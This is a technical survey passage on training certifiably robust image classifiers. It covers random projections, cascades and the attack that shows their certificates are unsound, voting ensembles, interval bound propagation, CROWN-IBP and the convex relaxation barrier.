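At least two certified training methods from 2020 still used random projections. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) added two regularisers to tighten the bound. One was less affected by the noise from the projections and gave higher certified accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The paper nevertheless credits the projections with a "huge efficiency boost" and leaves to future work the problem of tightening the bound with the same amount of computation.

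*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) presented the more successful method, COLT, which trains one layer at a time against attacks that search a convex outer bound of that layer's possible values. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% clean accuracy, compared with 53.89% and 68.28% for the 2018 residual network. COLT's outer bounds are zonotopes, sets made of a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. A unit's value can therefore differ from its centre by at most the sum of the absolute values of that unit's entries in those vectors. This sum is again an l1 norm, which COLT estimates with Cauchy projections and medians.

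*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reimplemented COLT in JAX, a numerical computing library, to compare training times fairly. Computing medians over large arrays was slow in JAX, so the new version estimates the norm with the geometric mean and clips extreme Cauchy draws to keep training stable. Its clean accuracy was similar to the original's. The paper's own training method, IBP-R, bounds the hidden units with plain intervals instead of random projections. These intervals take about four network evaluations in total and are sound without exact recomputation.

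## Cascades of certified networks and the flaw in their certificate, 2018 to 2022

Random projections made it possible to train larger networks, but the bound's penalty on the weights, which grows with the radius, still drove many of the networks' filters to zero. Wong and colleagues concluded that a single network was over-regularised. They proposed training a sequence of networks, called a cascade, in which later networks handle the images that earlier ones cannot certify.

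### Training and prediction

The first network trains on the whole training set. The algorithm then removes every image that this network certifies, trains a second network on the rest, and repeats. The removal test uses the predicted label, not the correct one, so it also removes images certified with a wrong label. Later networks could not correct such a mistake anyway, because of how the cascade makes predictions.

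A new image goes through the networks in order. The first network whose margin bounds are all positive provides both the label and the certificate. If no network certifies the image, the algorithm returns "no certificate".

The best cascade in each l-infinity setting had the following results, with published error rates in brackets. The single-network columns are for one network of the same design.

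| Dataset and radius | Design | Certified, single | Certified, cascade (claimed) | Clean, single | Clean, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 95.01% | 96.87% (3.13%) | 98.63% | 96.87% (3.13%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 56.90% | 66.36% (33.64%) | 85.13% | 66.36% (33.64%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 53.89% | 63.59% (36.41%) | 68.28% | 64.07% (35.93%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 21.78% | 29.05% (70.95%) | 28.67% | 29.23% (70.77%) |

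The largest gain was for l2 perturbations. On MNIST at radius 1.58, a cascade of small networks raised the claimed certified accuracy from 43.52% to 75.58%.

Cascades usually lowered clean accuracy. The clean error on MNIST at 0.1 more than doubled, and at 0.3 the cascade misclassified a third of the unperturbed images. Wong and colleagues expected this drop, since a cascade pushes clean and certified accuracy towards the same value. An image that the first network classifies correctly but cannot certify goes to a later network, which was trained only on images that earlier networks could not certify and may certify a wrong label. Clean accuracy rose slightly only at 8/255, where a single network already misclassified most images.

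### Why the certificate fails

The claimed certified accuracies assume that a cascade is robust wherever one of its networks issues a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this assumption is false, even if every network in the cascade has a sound certificate.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the radius is 1, and the classes are red and blue. Network A predicts red below 0 and blue above, and certifies every point more than 1 away from 0. Network B always predicts red, so it certifies every point. Both certificates are sound.

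In a cascade with A first and B second, A cannot certify its prediction at 0.5, so the cascade uses B and certifies red. At 1.2, only 0.7 away, A certifies blue, so the cascade predicts blue. B's certificate at 0.5 guarantees that B's prediction stays the same nearby, but not that the cascade will still use B.

Adding B also invalidates certificates that were valid for A alone. At 1.2, A correctly certifies blue, since it predicts blue everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. But at 0.9, within that range, A has no certificate, so the cascade returns B's prediction of red. The cascade certifies every point on the line, but its certificates are false for every point between 0 and 2.

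Mangal and colleagues define a cascade slightly differently from the 2018 algorithm. If no network certifies the input, their version returns the last network's label without a certificate. Their proof does not depend on this difference, because their counterexample, like the one above, involves only certified predictions.

### What a cascade can guarantee

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* also criticises an earlier theoretical paper on cascades, *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022). Blum and colleagues showed that an algorithm that produces networks robust on only a small share of inputs can be used to build a cascade that is robust on most of them, but under stronger conditions than the 2018 method imposed.

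One condition is robustness at twice the radius. If a network's prediction is constant within $2\epsilon$ of an image, an exact certifier will certify the image and every copy perturbed by at most $\epsilon$, so an attacker cannot make certification fail as it does for A between 1.2 and 0.9. Blum and colleagues proved that robustness at the original radius is not enough in general if it holds on at most half of the inputs.

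An earlier network could still certify a different label for the perturbed copy. The theorem limits this by requiring low clean error. Suppose each new network is robust at $2\epsilon$ on at least a share $\beta$ of the inputs that no earlier network covers, and misclassifies at most a share $\beta\eta/2$ of them. Then, with high probability,

$$T = \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{\beta}$$

networks are enough to bring the error under the worst attack down to $\eta$. For $\beta$ and $\eta$ both equal to 10%, that means 30 networks, each of which may misclassify only 0.5% of the inputs left over by the others. Nothing in the 2018 experiments came close to this on CIFAR-10, where even the first network misclassified more than 30% of all test images.

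Mangal and colleagues' result is consistent with this theorem, which bounds the average error over a distribution of inputs. But the result means that the cascade's certificate for an individual input is not a proof.

### Attacking the published cascades

Mangal and colleagues tested how much the flaw matters in practice by attacking the cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had released. The attack looks for a perturbation that makes the cascade switch to a network with a different prediction.

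For an image $x$ that the cascade labels $y$, the attack first lists the networks that predict something other than $y$ at $x$. It can ignore the rest. If a network certifies a point within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it must predict the same label at both, so a network that predicts $y$ at $x$ can never certify another label nearby. The last network is always on the list, because it can determine the label without a certificate. For each network on the list, the attack runs 100 PGD steps towards a point where every earlier network fails to certify and the chosen one succeeds. (For the last network, a wrong label is enough.)

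Computing the certificates at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the logits as a proxy. It makes the earlier networks' logits as equal as possible and increases the chosen network's confidence in its own prediction.

The results for l-infinity perturbations are below. Mangal and colleagues recomputed the certified figures from the released networks, so these figures differ somewhat from those published in 2018.

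| Dataset and radius | Design | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small, exact training | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
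| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |

In every row, accuracy under attack is lower than the cascade's certified accuracy, which would be impossible if the certificate were sound. The same is true of all six l2 cascades they tested. On MNIST at 0.1, the attack succeeded on 82% to 89% of the images that the cascade had correctly classified and certified.

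The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where a cascade of six large networks trained for l2 perturbations lost only 2.70% of its certified images. The perturbation radii are much larger on MNIST, which probably gives the attack more room to move an image from one network to another. The number of networks does not explain the difference.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best single network. This was true in only seven of their fifteen settings, all on MNIST, and in one of the seven the difference was just 0.06 points. In all seven CIFAR-10 settings, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than the single network's certified accuracy. A more thorough attack could lower the cascades' figures further, so these results don't show that the cascades are more robust than a single network.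 On the small MNIST cascade at 0.3, an attack that used the actual certificates instead of the logits lowered accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%, but took about 70 times as long per batch.

The attack figures also include cases where the last network gave a wrong label without a certificate. The 2018 algorithm would have returned "no certificate" for these, which is safer but still leaves the image without a correct label.

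The cascade with the highest claimed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63.59% at 2/255, was not tested because the release contained only one of its residual networks. Its actual robustness is unknown, but the theorem invalidates its guarantee too. The highest certified accuracies from the 2018 paper that remain valid are therefore those of single networks, 96.33% on MNIST at 0.1 and 53.89% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

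### Voting

Mangal and colleagues proposed weighted voting as a sound way to combine certified networks. Each network has a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the class with the most votes wins. Let $V_1(j)$ be the total weight of the networks that predict class $j$ with a certificate, and $V_0$ the total weight of those that have no certificate at this input. The ensemble certifies the winning class $y$ if

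$$V_1(y) \;>\; V_0 + V_1(j) \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

A network with a certificate votes the same way everywhere in the ball. At worst, every network without one switches to the same rival class, and the inequality ensures that $y$ still wins. With equal weights, the ensemble of networks A and B from the example above certifies nothing at 0.5 or 1.2, because no class has more than half of the total vote certified. At −2, both networks certify red, so the ensemble does too.

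A voting ensemble can in principle certify more images than any of its members. For example, three equally weighted networks might each correctly certify 50 of 100 images. The first certifies images 1 to 50, the second 26 to 75, and the third 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 images is then certified by two of the three networks, a majority, so certified accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

The gain from voting depends on how the networks' certificates overlap. If three networks each certify 50 of 100 images, they have 150 certificates in total. Each image needs two, so voting can certify at most 75 images. It reaches that maximum only if every image with a certificate has exactly two, since a third is wasted, and so is one that no other network matches. If the networks certified images independently, only half of the images would have at least two certificates, the same share that each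 network certifies alone, and voting would gain nothing.

In the first trials, voting never certified more images than the best single network. The released cascades were poorly suited to voting because each network had trained on images that the earlier ones could not certify, and the networks had very little overlap in the images they certified. With equal weights, the cascade of small MNIST networks with exact training certified 0.01% of images at radius 0.1, compared with 95.54% for its best member. Mangal and colleagues then chose the weights by optimising the margin of certified votes on labelled data. In most cases, the first network received more than 99% of the weight, which reduced the ensemble to that network.

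They also trained three networks on the full training set from different random starting weights, but these were too similar to gain from voting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, equal voting certified 43.48% of images and weighted voting 42.35%, against 46.43% for the best single network. None of the networks in these trials had been trained to overlap in the way the 75% example requires, and Mangal and colleagues left that to future work.

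### Certifying the choice of network

Another way to repair a cascade could be to prove that the same network handles every input in the ball. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 design of this kind called ACE. A selector sends each input either to a network trained for certification or to a more accurate one without guarantees. ACE certifies a prediction only if it can certify both the selector's choice and the chosen network's label. In the example on the line, the switch from B to A between 0.5 and 1.2 would prevent a certificate at 0.5.

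Horváth and colleagues extended the design to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability, but the method works with much larger networks. On ImageNet, their system had 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.0.

### Several verifiers for one network

Trying several verifiers in turn is sound if they all check the same network. Each certificate is then a proof about the same fixed function, so an input is robust if any verifier certifies it. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies this to randomised smoothing by calculating several certified radii from the same noisy samples and keeping the largest, which adds almost no computation.

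Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run verifiers in order of increasing computation and stop at the first one that certifies the input. The certified set is the union of the sets that the individual verifiers certify, so it is at least as large as any single verifier's. They combined Wong and Kolter's bound with the semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues developed for networks trained in any way, and tested the pair on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 units.

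On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, their bound certified 82% of the inputs at radius 0.1, and the semidefinite program raised this to 88%. Running the semidefinite program only on the remaining 18% of inputs reduced the average time per input from 329 minutes to 59. Starting with a looser semidefinite program and adding constraints only when they were likely to help reduced it to 35 minutes. On a network trained with the 2018 semidefinite method, Wong and Kolter's bound certified only 42% of the inputs, so more of them needed the semidefinite program and the average time was 191 minutes. Together, the two verifiers again certified 88%.

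For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, PGD found adversarial examples for the 12% of inputs that were not certified, so no sound verifier could have certified more.

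## Looser interval bounds train better networks, 2018 to 2021

Wong and Kolter had rejected layerwise intervals because, on their test network, the interval for the first output was more than 600 times as wide as its true range. A year later, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on this kind of bound. At large radii, they certified far more images than the convex outer bound had, and an epoch (one pass through the training data) took seconds instead of minutes. Wong and Kolter had measured the intervals on random weights, but training on the interval bound changes the weights to make the intervals tighter.

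Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) had already trained networks on intervals in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once, using a simple shape such as a box or a zonotope to represent the set. Their system, DiffAI, makes this computation differentiable, so the bounds can serve as a training loss. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) described a later version that trained networks as large as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. Gowal and colleagues also used boxes but changed the loss and the training schedule, and they argued against the earlier view that good certified accuracy requires a tighter shape.

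### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the interval $[x - \epsilon,\, x + \epsilon]$ for each pixel. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, it is easiest to describe the intervals by their centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$:

$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The new interval runs from $\mu_k - r_k$ to $\mu_k + r_k$. An activation that never decreases, such as the ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, is even simpler, because the algorithm just applies it to both endpoints. The whole computation takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes, however many ReLUs are unstable.

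For the two-pixel network from the 2017 method, whose margin is $3.5 - z_1 - z_2$, the interval bound was −0.5 at radius 1. At radius $\epsilon$ the bound is $3.5 - 4\epsilon$, so IBP can certify this network only up to a radius of 0.875, compared with 1.17 for the convex outer bound.

### Three changes that made intervals trainable

Gowal and colleagues do not bound the logits separately. The last layer is linear, and so is the margin $c^\top \hat z_K$ between two classes, so they merge the two into one linear function of the last hidden layer:

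$$c^\top(Wz + b) = (W^\top c)^\top z + c^\top b$$

Suppose the correct logit is $z$ and the wrong one is $z - 1$, with $z$ between 0 and 2, so the margin is always 1. Bounding the two logits separately gives a lower bound on the margin of $0 - 1 = -1$, the lowest correct logit minus the highest wrong one. After merging, $z$ cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

The loss combines the ordinary cross-entropy $\ell$ with its worst-case version:

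$$\kappa\, \ell(\hat z_K, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z_K^{\text{worst}}, y)$$

Here $\hat z_K^{\text{worst}}$ contains the lowest possible value of the correct logit and the highest possible values of the others. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$, which is equivalent to ordinary training, and gradually lowers $\kappa$ to 1/2 or 0.

Over the same period, the radius rises from zero to its target. Such a schedule had helped Wong and Kolter's training converge, but IBP depends on it. On MNIST at radius 0.4, no network trained without the schedule exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the same as labelling every digit a one. Gowal and colleagues also found that networks generalised better when the target radius was larger than the test radius. They trained a network at 0.4 and tested it at 0.3.

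The other two changes, cross-entropy and merging, matter less in large networks. On the same MNIST task, Gowal and colleagues compared their loss with a softplus loss of the kind used in DiffAI. Together, the two changes raised median certified accuracy from 69.91% to 75.06% for their small network and from 81.68% to 83.67% for their large one.

### Certified accuracy and training time

The large network has 230,000 hidden units, about five times as many as the biggest plain convolutional network in the 2018 work on random projections. To measure certified accuracy, Gowal and colleagues gave an integer-programming solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear program, and counted the image as uncertified if both failed. The table compares the results with those from intervals alone. Published error rates are in brackets.

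| Dataset and radius | Clean | Under PGD | Certified, intervals | Certified, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% (1.06%) | 97.89% (2.11%) | 97.08% (2.92%) | 97.77% (2.23%) |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.34% (1.66%) | 96.10% (3.90%) | 95.47% (4.53%) | 95.52% (4.48%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% (1.66%) | 93.88% (6.12%) | 91.79% (8.21%) | 91.95% (8.05%) |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.34% (1.66%) | 89.66% (10.34%) | 84.99% (15.01%) | 85.12% (14.88%) |
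| SVHN, 0.01 | 85.18% (14.82%) | 67.54% (32.46%) | 60.65% (39.35%) | 62.40% (37.60%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% (29.84%) | 54.91% (45.09%) | 44.12% (55.88%) | 50.02% (49.98%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% (50.51%) | 34.77% (65.23%) | 31.56% (68.44%) | 32.04% (67.96%) |

IBP's advantage is greatest at large radii. On MNIST at 0.3, the best single network in the 2018 paper on random projections had a certified accuracy of 56.90%. Part of the gap to IBP comes from the verifier. When Gowal and colleagues retrained the convex method and verified it with the same solver they used for IBP, it reached 73.08%. That is still 19 points below IBP, and clean accuracy was also 12 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the retrained convex method had a certified accuracy of 20.79%.

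The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the retrained convex method and IBP scored about the same, at 50.04% (49.96%) and 50.02%. The residual network from 2018 was still better than both, at 53.89%.

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 came from training that included an additional loss on images perturbed by PGD. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) learned this from Gowal and colleagues and reported it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09% (72.91% error) with the solver and 26.48% (73.52%) with intervals alone. Zhang and colleagues reached 29.19% (70.81%) in their own IBP runs. These figures reduce the advantage of pure interval training over the convex outer bound at this radius from ten points to between five and eight.

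The difference in training time is much larger. For the small MNIST network on one Titan Xp GPU, Gowal and colleagues measured the following times per epoch:

| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 |
| IBP | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 |
| Convex outer bound, 50 projections | about 120 |

IBP was faster than adversarial training, which gives no proof of robustness. Gowal and colleagues used the time saved to train bigger networks with larger batches and to search more extensively for good settings. They could not train their large network with the convex method. Their CIFAR-10 runs still took a lot of computation, with 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's tensor processing units.

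Interval bounds also gave the first certificates on images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The network had 1.8 million hidden units and was certifiably correct on 6.13% of the images at radius 1/255. That is well above the 0.1% expected from always giving the same answer, but too low to be of practical use. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same architecture after standard training.

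### How the intervals become tight

On most of these networks, an exhaustive solver certifies only slightly more images than interval bounds do. The difference is under one percentage point on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but nearly six points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Gowal and colleagues also plotted the interval bounds for a toy network. The box around the possible outputs was very loose at first and tightened during training.

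Intervals are loose when contributions cancel. In two linear layers with no ReLU between them, the true half-width of the output is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, but IBP computes $|W_2||W_1|\,r$. The IBP value is larger whenever an input reaches the same output along paths with opposite signs.

The two-pixel network has this problem. Its hidden inputs are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. When both units are active, the second pixel cancels from the sum of their outputs, but IBP counts it twice at full size. If training shrinks the second pixel's weights to zero, both hidden inputs become $x_1$, each output is at most 1, and the IBP bound rises from −0.5 to $3.5 - 1 - 1 = 1.5$. The true worst margin stays at 1.5, so the network is no more robust than before. IBP can now certify the network, but the network can no longer use any information from the second pixel.

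Training on the IBP loss encourages such changes because the half-widths depend directly on the absolute values of the weights. The trained networks had extremely sparse filters, though the convex method produced even sparser ones. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP severely limits a network's usable capacity, which often makes larger networks preferable.

A network that has adapted to intervals can be hard to certify by other means. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and certified them in three ways:

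| Dataset and radius | Convex outer bound | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.10% (8.90%) | 92.95% (7.05%) | 94.17% (5.83%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.23% (97.77%) | 34.74% (65.26%) | 89.32% (10.68%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.06% (62.94%) | 39.17% (60.83%) | 41.25% (58.75%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8.56% (91.44%) | 17.32% (82.68%) | 26.66% (73.34%) |

The looser interval method can certify more than the convex outer bound or CROWN because those methods replace a ReLU's lower edge with a single line that can go below zero. For a unit whose input lies between −2 and 2 and whose output is added to the margin, an interval guarantees that the output is at least 0. The convex outer bound uses the line $\hat z/2$, which falls to −1, and CROWN uses $\hat z$ itself, which falls to −2. These lines help when other units depend on the same pixels, since the common terms can cancel, but they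 loosen the bound when nothing cancels. Solving the linear program exactly would avoid this, because the triangle always lies inside the interval's box.

### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are tight at the end of training but very loose at the beginning, which made IBP unstable and sensitive to its settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound early in training.

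The method first runs IBP forward to get limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. These limits determine the lines that CROWN puts above and below each ReLU. A backward pass then bounds the margin for each class by a linear function of the image. In the two-pixel network this gives 0.5, the same as the convex outer bound, because intervals are exact for the first hidden layer. In deeper networks the hidden limits are looser than CROWN's own, which makes the final bound looser too.

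Skipping CROWN for the hidden units saves most of the computation. In a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units, computing every limit with CROWN takes roughly $Ln$ times as long as a forward pass. For CROWN-IBP's backward pass, the factor is about the number of classes, which is ten on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This pass can also handle convolutions efficiently because it starts from a small matrix with one row per class. On a small MNIST network, the convex outer bound with 50 projections was eight times slower than CROWN-IBP and needed four times as much memory.

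The training loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds:

$$(1-\beta)\, m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

Both are valid lower bounds, so their average is valid too. In most experiments $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0 while the radius rose, so the last part of training used intervals alone. Zhang and colleagues suspected that keeping the linear bound at a large radius would over-regularise the network. They kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

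At that radius, CROWN-IBP certified 53.97% of the images, making it the first interval-based method to match the residual network from 2018. Its clean accuracy was 71.52%, about three points higher than that network's. At 8/255 it certified 33.06%, almost four points more than Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs. On MNIST at 0.3 it certified 92.98%, using its own bounds and no solver. Zhang and colleagues also tried 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where nobody had reported certificates before, and certified 23.20%, more than the convex method had certified at 8/255.

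CROWN-IBP also trained more reliably than IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained 18 network designs on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10 with different schedules. Some IBP runs failed to converge when the radius rose quickly and the loss had no ordinary cross-entropy term. CROWN-IBP did consistently better under all the schedule lengths they tried.

### Loss fusion

One backward pass per class is too many with 200 or 1,000 classes, so Xu and colleagues bound the loss itself in a single pass, a technique they call loss fusion. With $m_j$ for the margin over class $j$, and $m_y = 0$ for the correct class, the cross-entropy is

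$$\log S, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{-m_j}$$

The function $e^{-m}$ is convex, so between the limits that IBP supplies, it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing every exponential with its line gives an upper bound on $S$ that is a single linear function of all the margins, and one backward pass can bound that function over the ball.

Loss fusion also uses one perturbation that is bad for the whole sum, instead of a separate one for each margin. Xu and colleagues proved that, given the same limits on the margins, the fused bound is never looser than the bound obtained by putting the lower limits into the cross-entropy.

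On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network trained on four GPUs took 11.9 seconds per epoch with standard training, 22.2 with IBP, and 56.1 with CROWN-IBP. Loss fusion cut CROWN-IBP's time to 33.4 seconds and its memory use from 20.5 GB to 10.3 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion ran out of memory.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this network reached a certified accuracy of 33.38%, compared with 30.44% for the same architecture trained with IBP. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, Xu and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 8.73%, compared with 6.13% for IBP, at almost the same clean accuracy. Their ImageNet network's accuracy under PGD was 10.26%, so a perfect verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by at most 1.53 percentage points.

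### Shorter training

By 2020 each epoch took little compute, but Xu and colleagues still needed 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 for the warm-up, in which the radius gradually rises. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for a long warm-up to two problems and cut the total to 160 epochs.

The first problem is the random weights at the start. Let $\Delta_i$ be the width of the intervals at layer $i$, before the ReLU. If the weights are symmetric around zero, the ReLU halves the average width, and a layer with $n_i$ inputs per unit multiplies it by

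$$\frac{E[\Delta_i]}{E[\Delta_{i-1}]} = \frac{n_i}{2}\, E|W_i|$$

With a common default called Xavier initialisation, this factor is $\sqrt{n_i}/4$, or 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs in their experiments. The same formula accounts for the width of the interval that Wong and Kolter had found useless. Their random weights had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, which makes the factor about 4 for each of the four layers with 100 inputs. At their radius of 0.05, the formula predicts an output interval of width 29, and they reported a width of 25.

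Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

The second problem is that IBP favours inactive ReLUs. A unit that always outputs zero has an interval of width zero, so making units inactive tightens the bound, and a short warm-up makes this worse. Too many inactive units leave the network with little capacity. Shi and colleagues found that batch normalisation after every layer helps, because it centres the intervals around zero before applying its learned shift. Wong and colleagues had found in 2018 that the same centring loosened the convex outer bound by making more ReLUs unstable. With intervals, the benefit of keeping units active outweighed any such loss.

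During the warm-up, two penalties address the same problems. One applies when a layer's average interval is much wider than the input's. The other applies when active and inactive units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best run certified 34.97% (65.03%) after 160 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, training for 80 epochs gave 17.64% (82.36%), compared with 15.86% after 800 epochs for Xu and colleagues. The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results alongside the total training times that Shi and colleagues estimated, converted to GPU-hours. The last two rows are averages over five runs.

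| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with an added PGD loss, 2018 | 3,200 | 45 | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 3,200 | 101 | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, 2020 | 2,000 | 58 | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| IBP with full batch normalisation, 2021 | 160 | 2.4 | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same with new initialisation and penalties, 2021 | 160 | 2.6 | 48.28% | 34.42% |

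Plain IBP with batch normalisation in every layer achieved most of the saving without the new initialisation, coming within half a percentage point of both CROWN-IBP results in less than a twentieth of the time. Without any batch normalisation, its certified accuracy was 30.57%. Adding the new initialisation on its own slightly lowered certified accuracy, from 32.99% to 32.37%, and it helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small weights hamper the early warm-up, when the radius is tiny and training is nearly standard, but they found it more useful in deeper networks.

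They also trained the same network, with full batch normalisation, for 160 epochs using CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. The resulting network certified 30.33%, less than with plain IBP, although CROWN-IBP used the tighter bound during the warm-up.

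## Why tighter relaxations did not help training, 2019 to 2025

Other groups also found that training with a tighter bound could lower certified accuracy, as in Shi and colleagues' last comparison. For a fixed network, a tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as a looser one. During training, however, the weights change in response to the bound, so the result also depends on which weights gradient descent reaches.

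### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues put nearly all relaxation-based verifiers of the time into one framework. These verifiers bound each activation separately, with a convex function below and a concave function above. The tightest bounds are the largest such convex function and the smallest such concave one, which form the triangle for an unstable ReLU. The tightest verifier in the framework is therefore a linear program that uses the triangle at every unstable ReLU and also computes the limits $l$ and $u$ with linear programs. IBP, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound are looser versions that require less computation.

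Dvijotham and colleagues had shown that, for ReLU networks, their dual method cannot get past this limit either. Salman and colleagues extended the result to sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, provided both methods use the same bounds on the hidden units. They called this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. The semidefinite relaxation lies outside the framework because it accounts for interactions between units in the same layer.

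To measure what the faster verifiers lose by using looser relaxations, the group solved the tightest relaxation exactly. For each image, this takes two linear programs per hidden unit and one per wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The table shows results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, with published error rates in brackets. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, which it reached on the networks without certified training.

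| Training and radius | Under PGD | Certified, exact solver | Certified, tightest relaxation | Certified, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.03 | 79.63% (20.37%) | 51.33% (48.67%) | 34.30% (65.70%) | 24.15% (75.85%) |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14% (15.86%) | 65.63% (34.37%) | 38.41% (61.59%) | 28.66% (71.34%) |
| Certified, 0.1 | 86.61% (13.39%) | 85.55% (14.45%) | 82.76% (17.24%) | 81.68% (18.32%) |
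| Certified, 0.3 | 42.71% (57.29%) | 40.15% (59.85%) | 39.83% (60.17%) | 33.15% (66.85%) |

On the adversarially trained network, solving the relaxation exactly certified ten percentage points more of the images than Wong and Kolter's bound, but this was still 46 points below the accuracy under PGD. The looseness of the relaxation accounts for at least 27 of those 46 points, because the exact solver proved that those images are robust. But after certified training at radius 0.3, the tightest relaxation came within a third of a point of the true robust accuracy.

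The group also searched for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks, the smallest perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius after standard or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times after certified training. For all CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

Salman and colleagues concluded that better algorithms for the same relaxation would not make verification tight. They did not think this had to limit training, because a training method can produce networks on which a loose bound is accurate, as IBP had already done.

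### Ways past the barrier

The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum of its inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, treat it as a function of all the inputs, each with its own range. The two-pixel network from the 2017 method shows the benefit. Its margin is $3.5 - z_1 - z_2$, with $z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and both pixels between −1 and 1. Since $x_1$ is at most 1,

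$$z_1 \le 1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 \le 1 - x_2$$

The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is therefore at most 2, so the bound on the margin is 1.5, which is exact. The triangles allowed a sum of 3 and gave a bound of 0.5.

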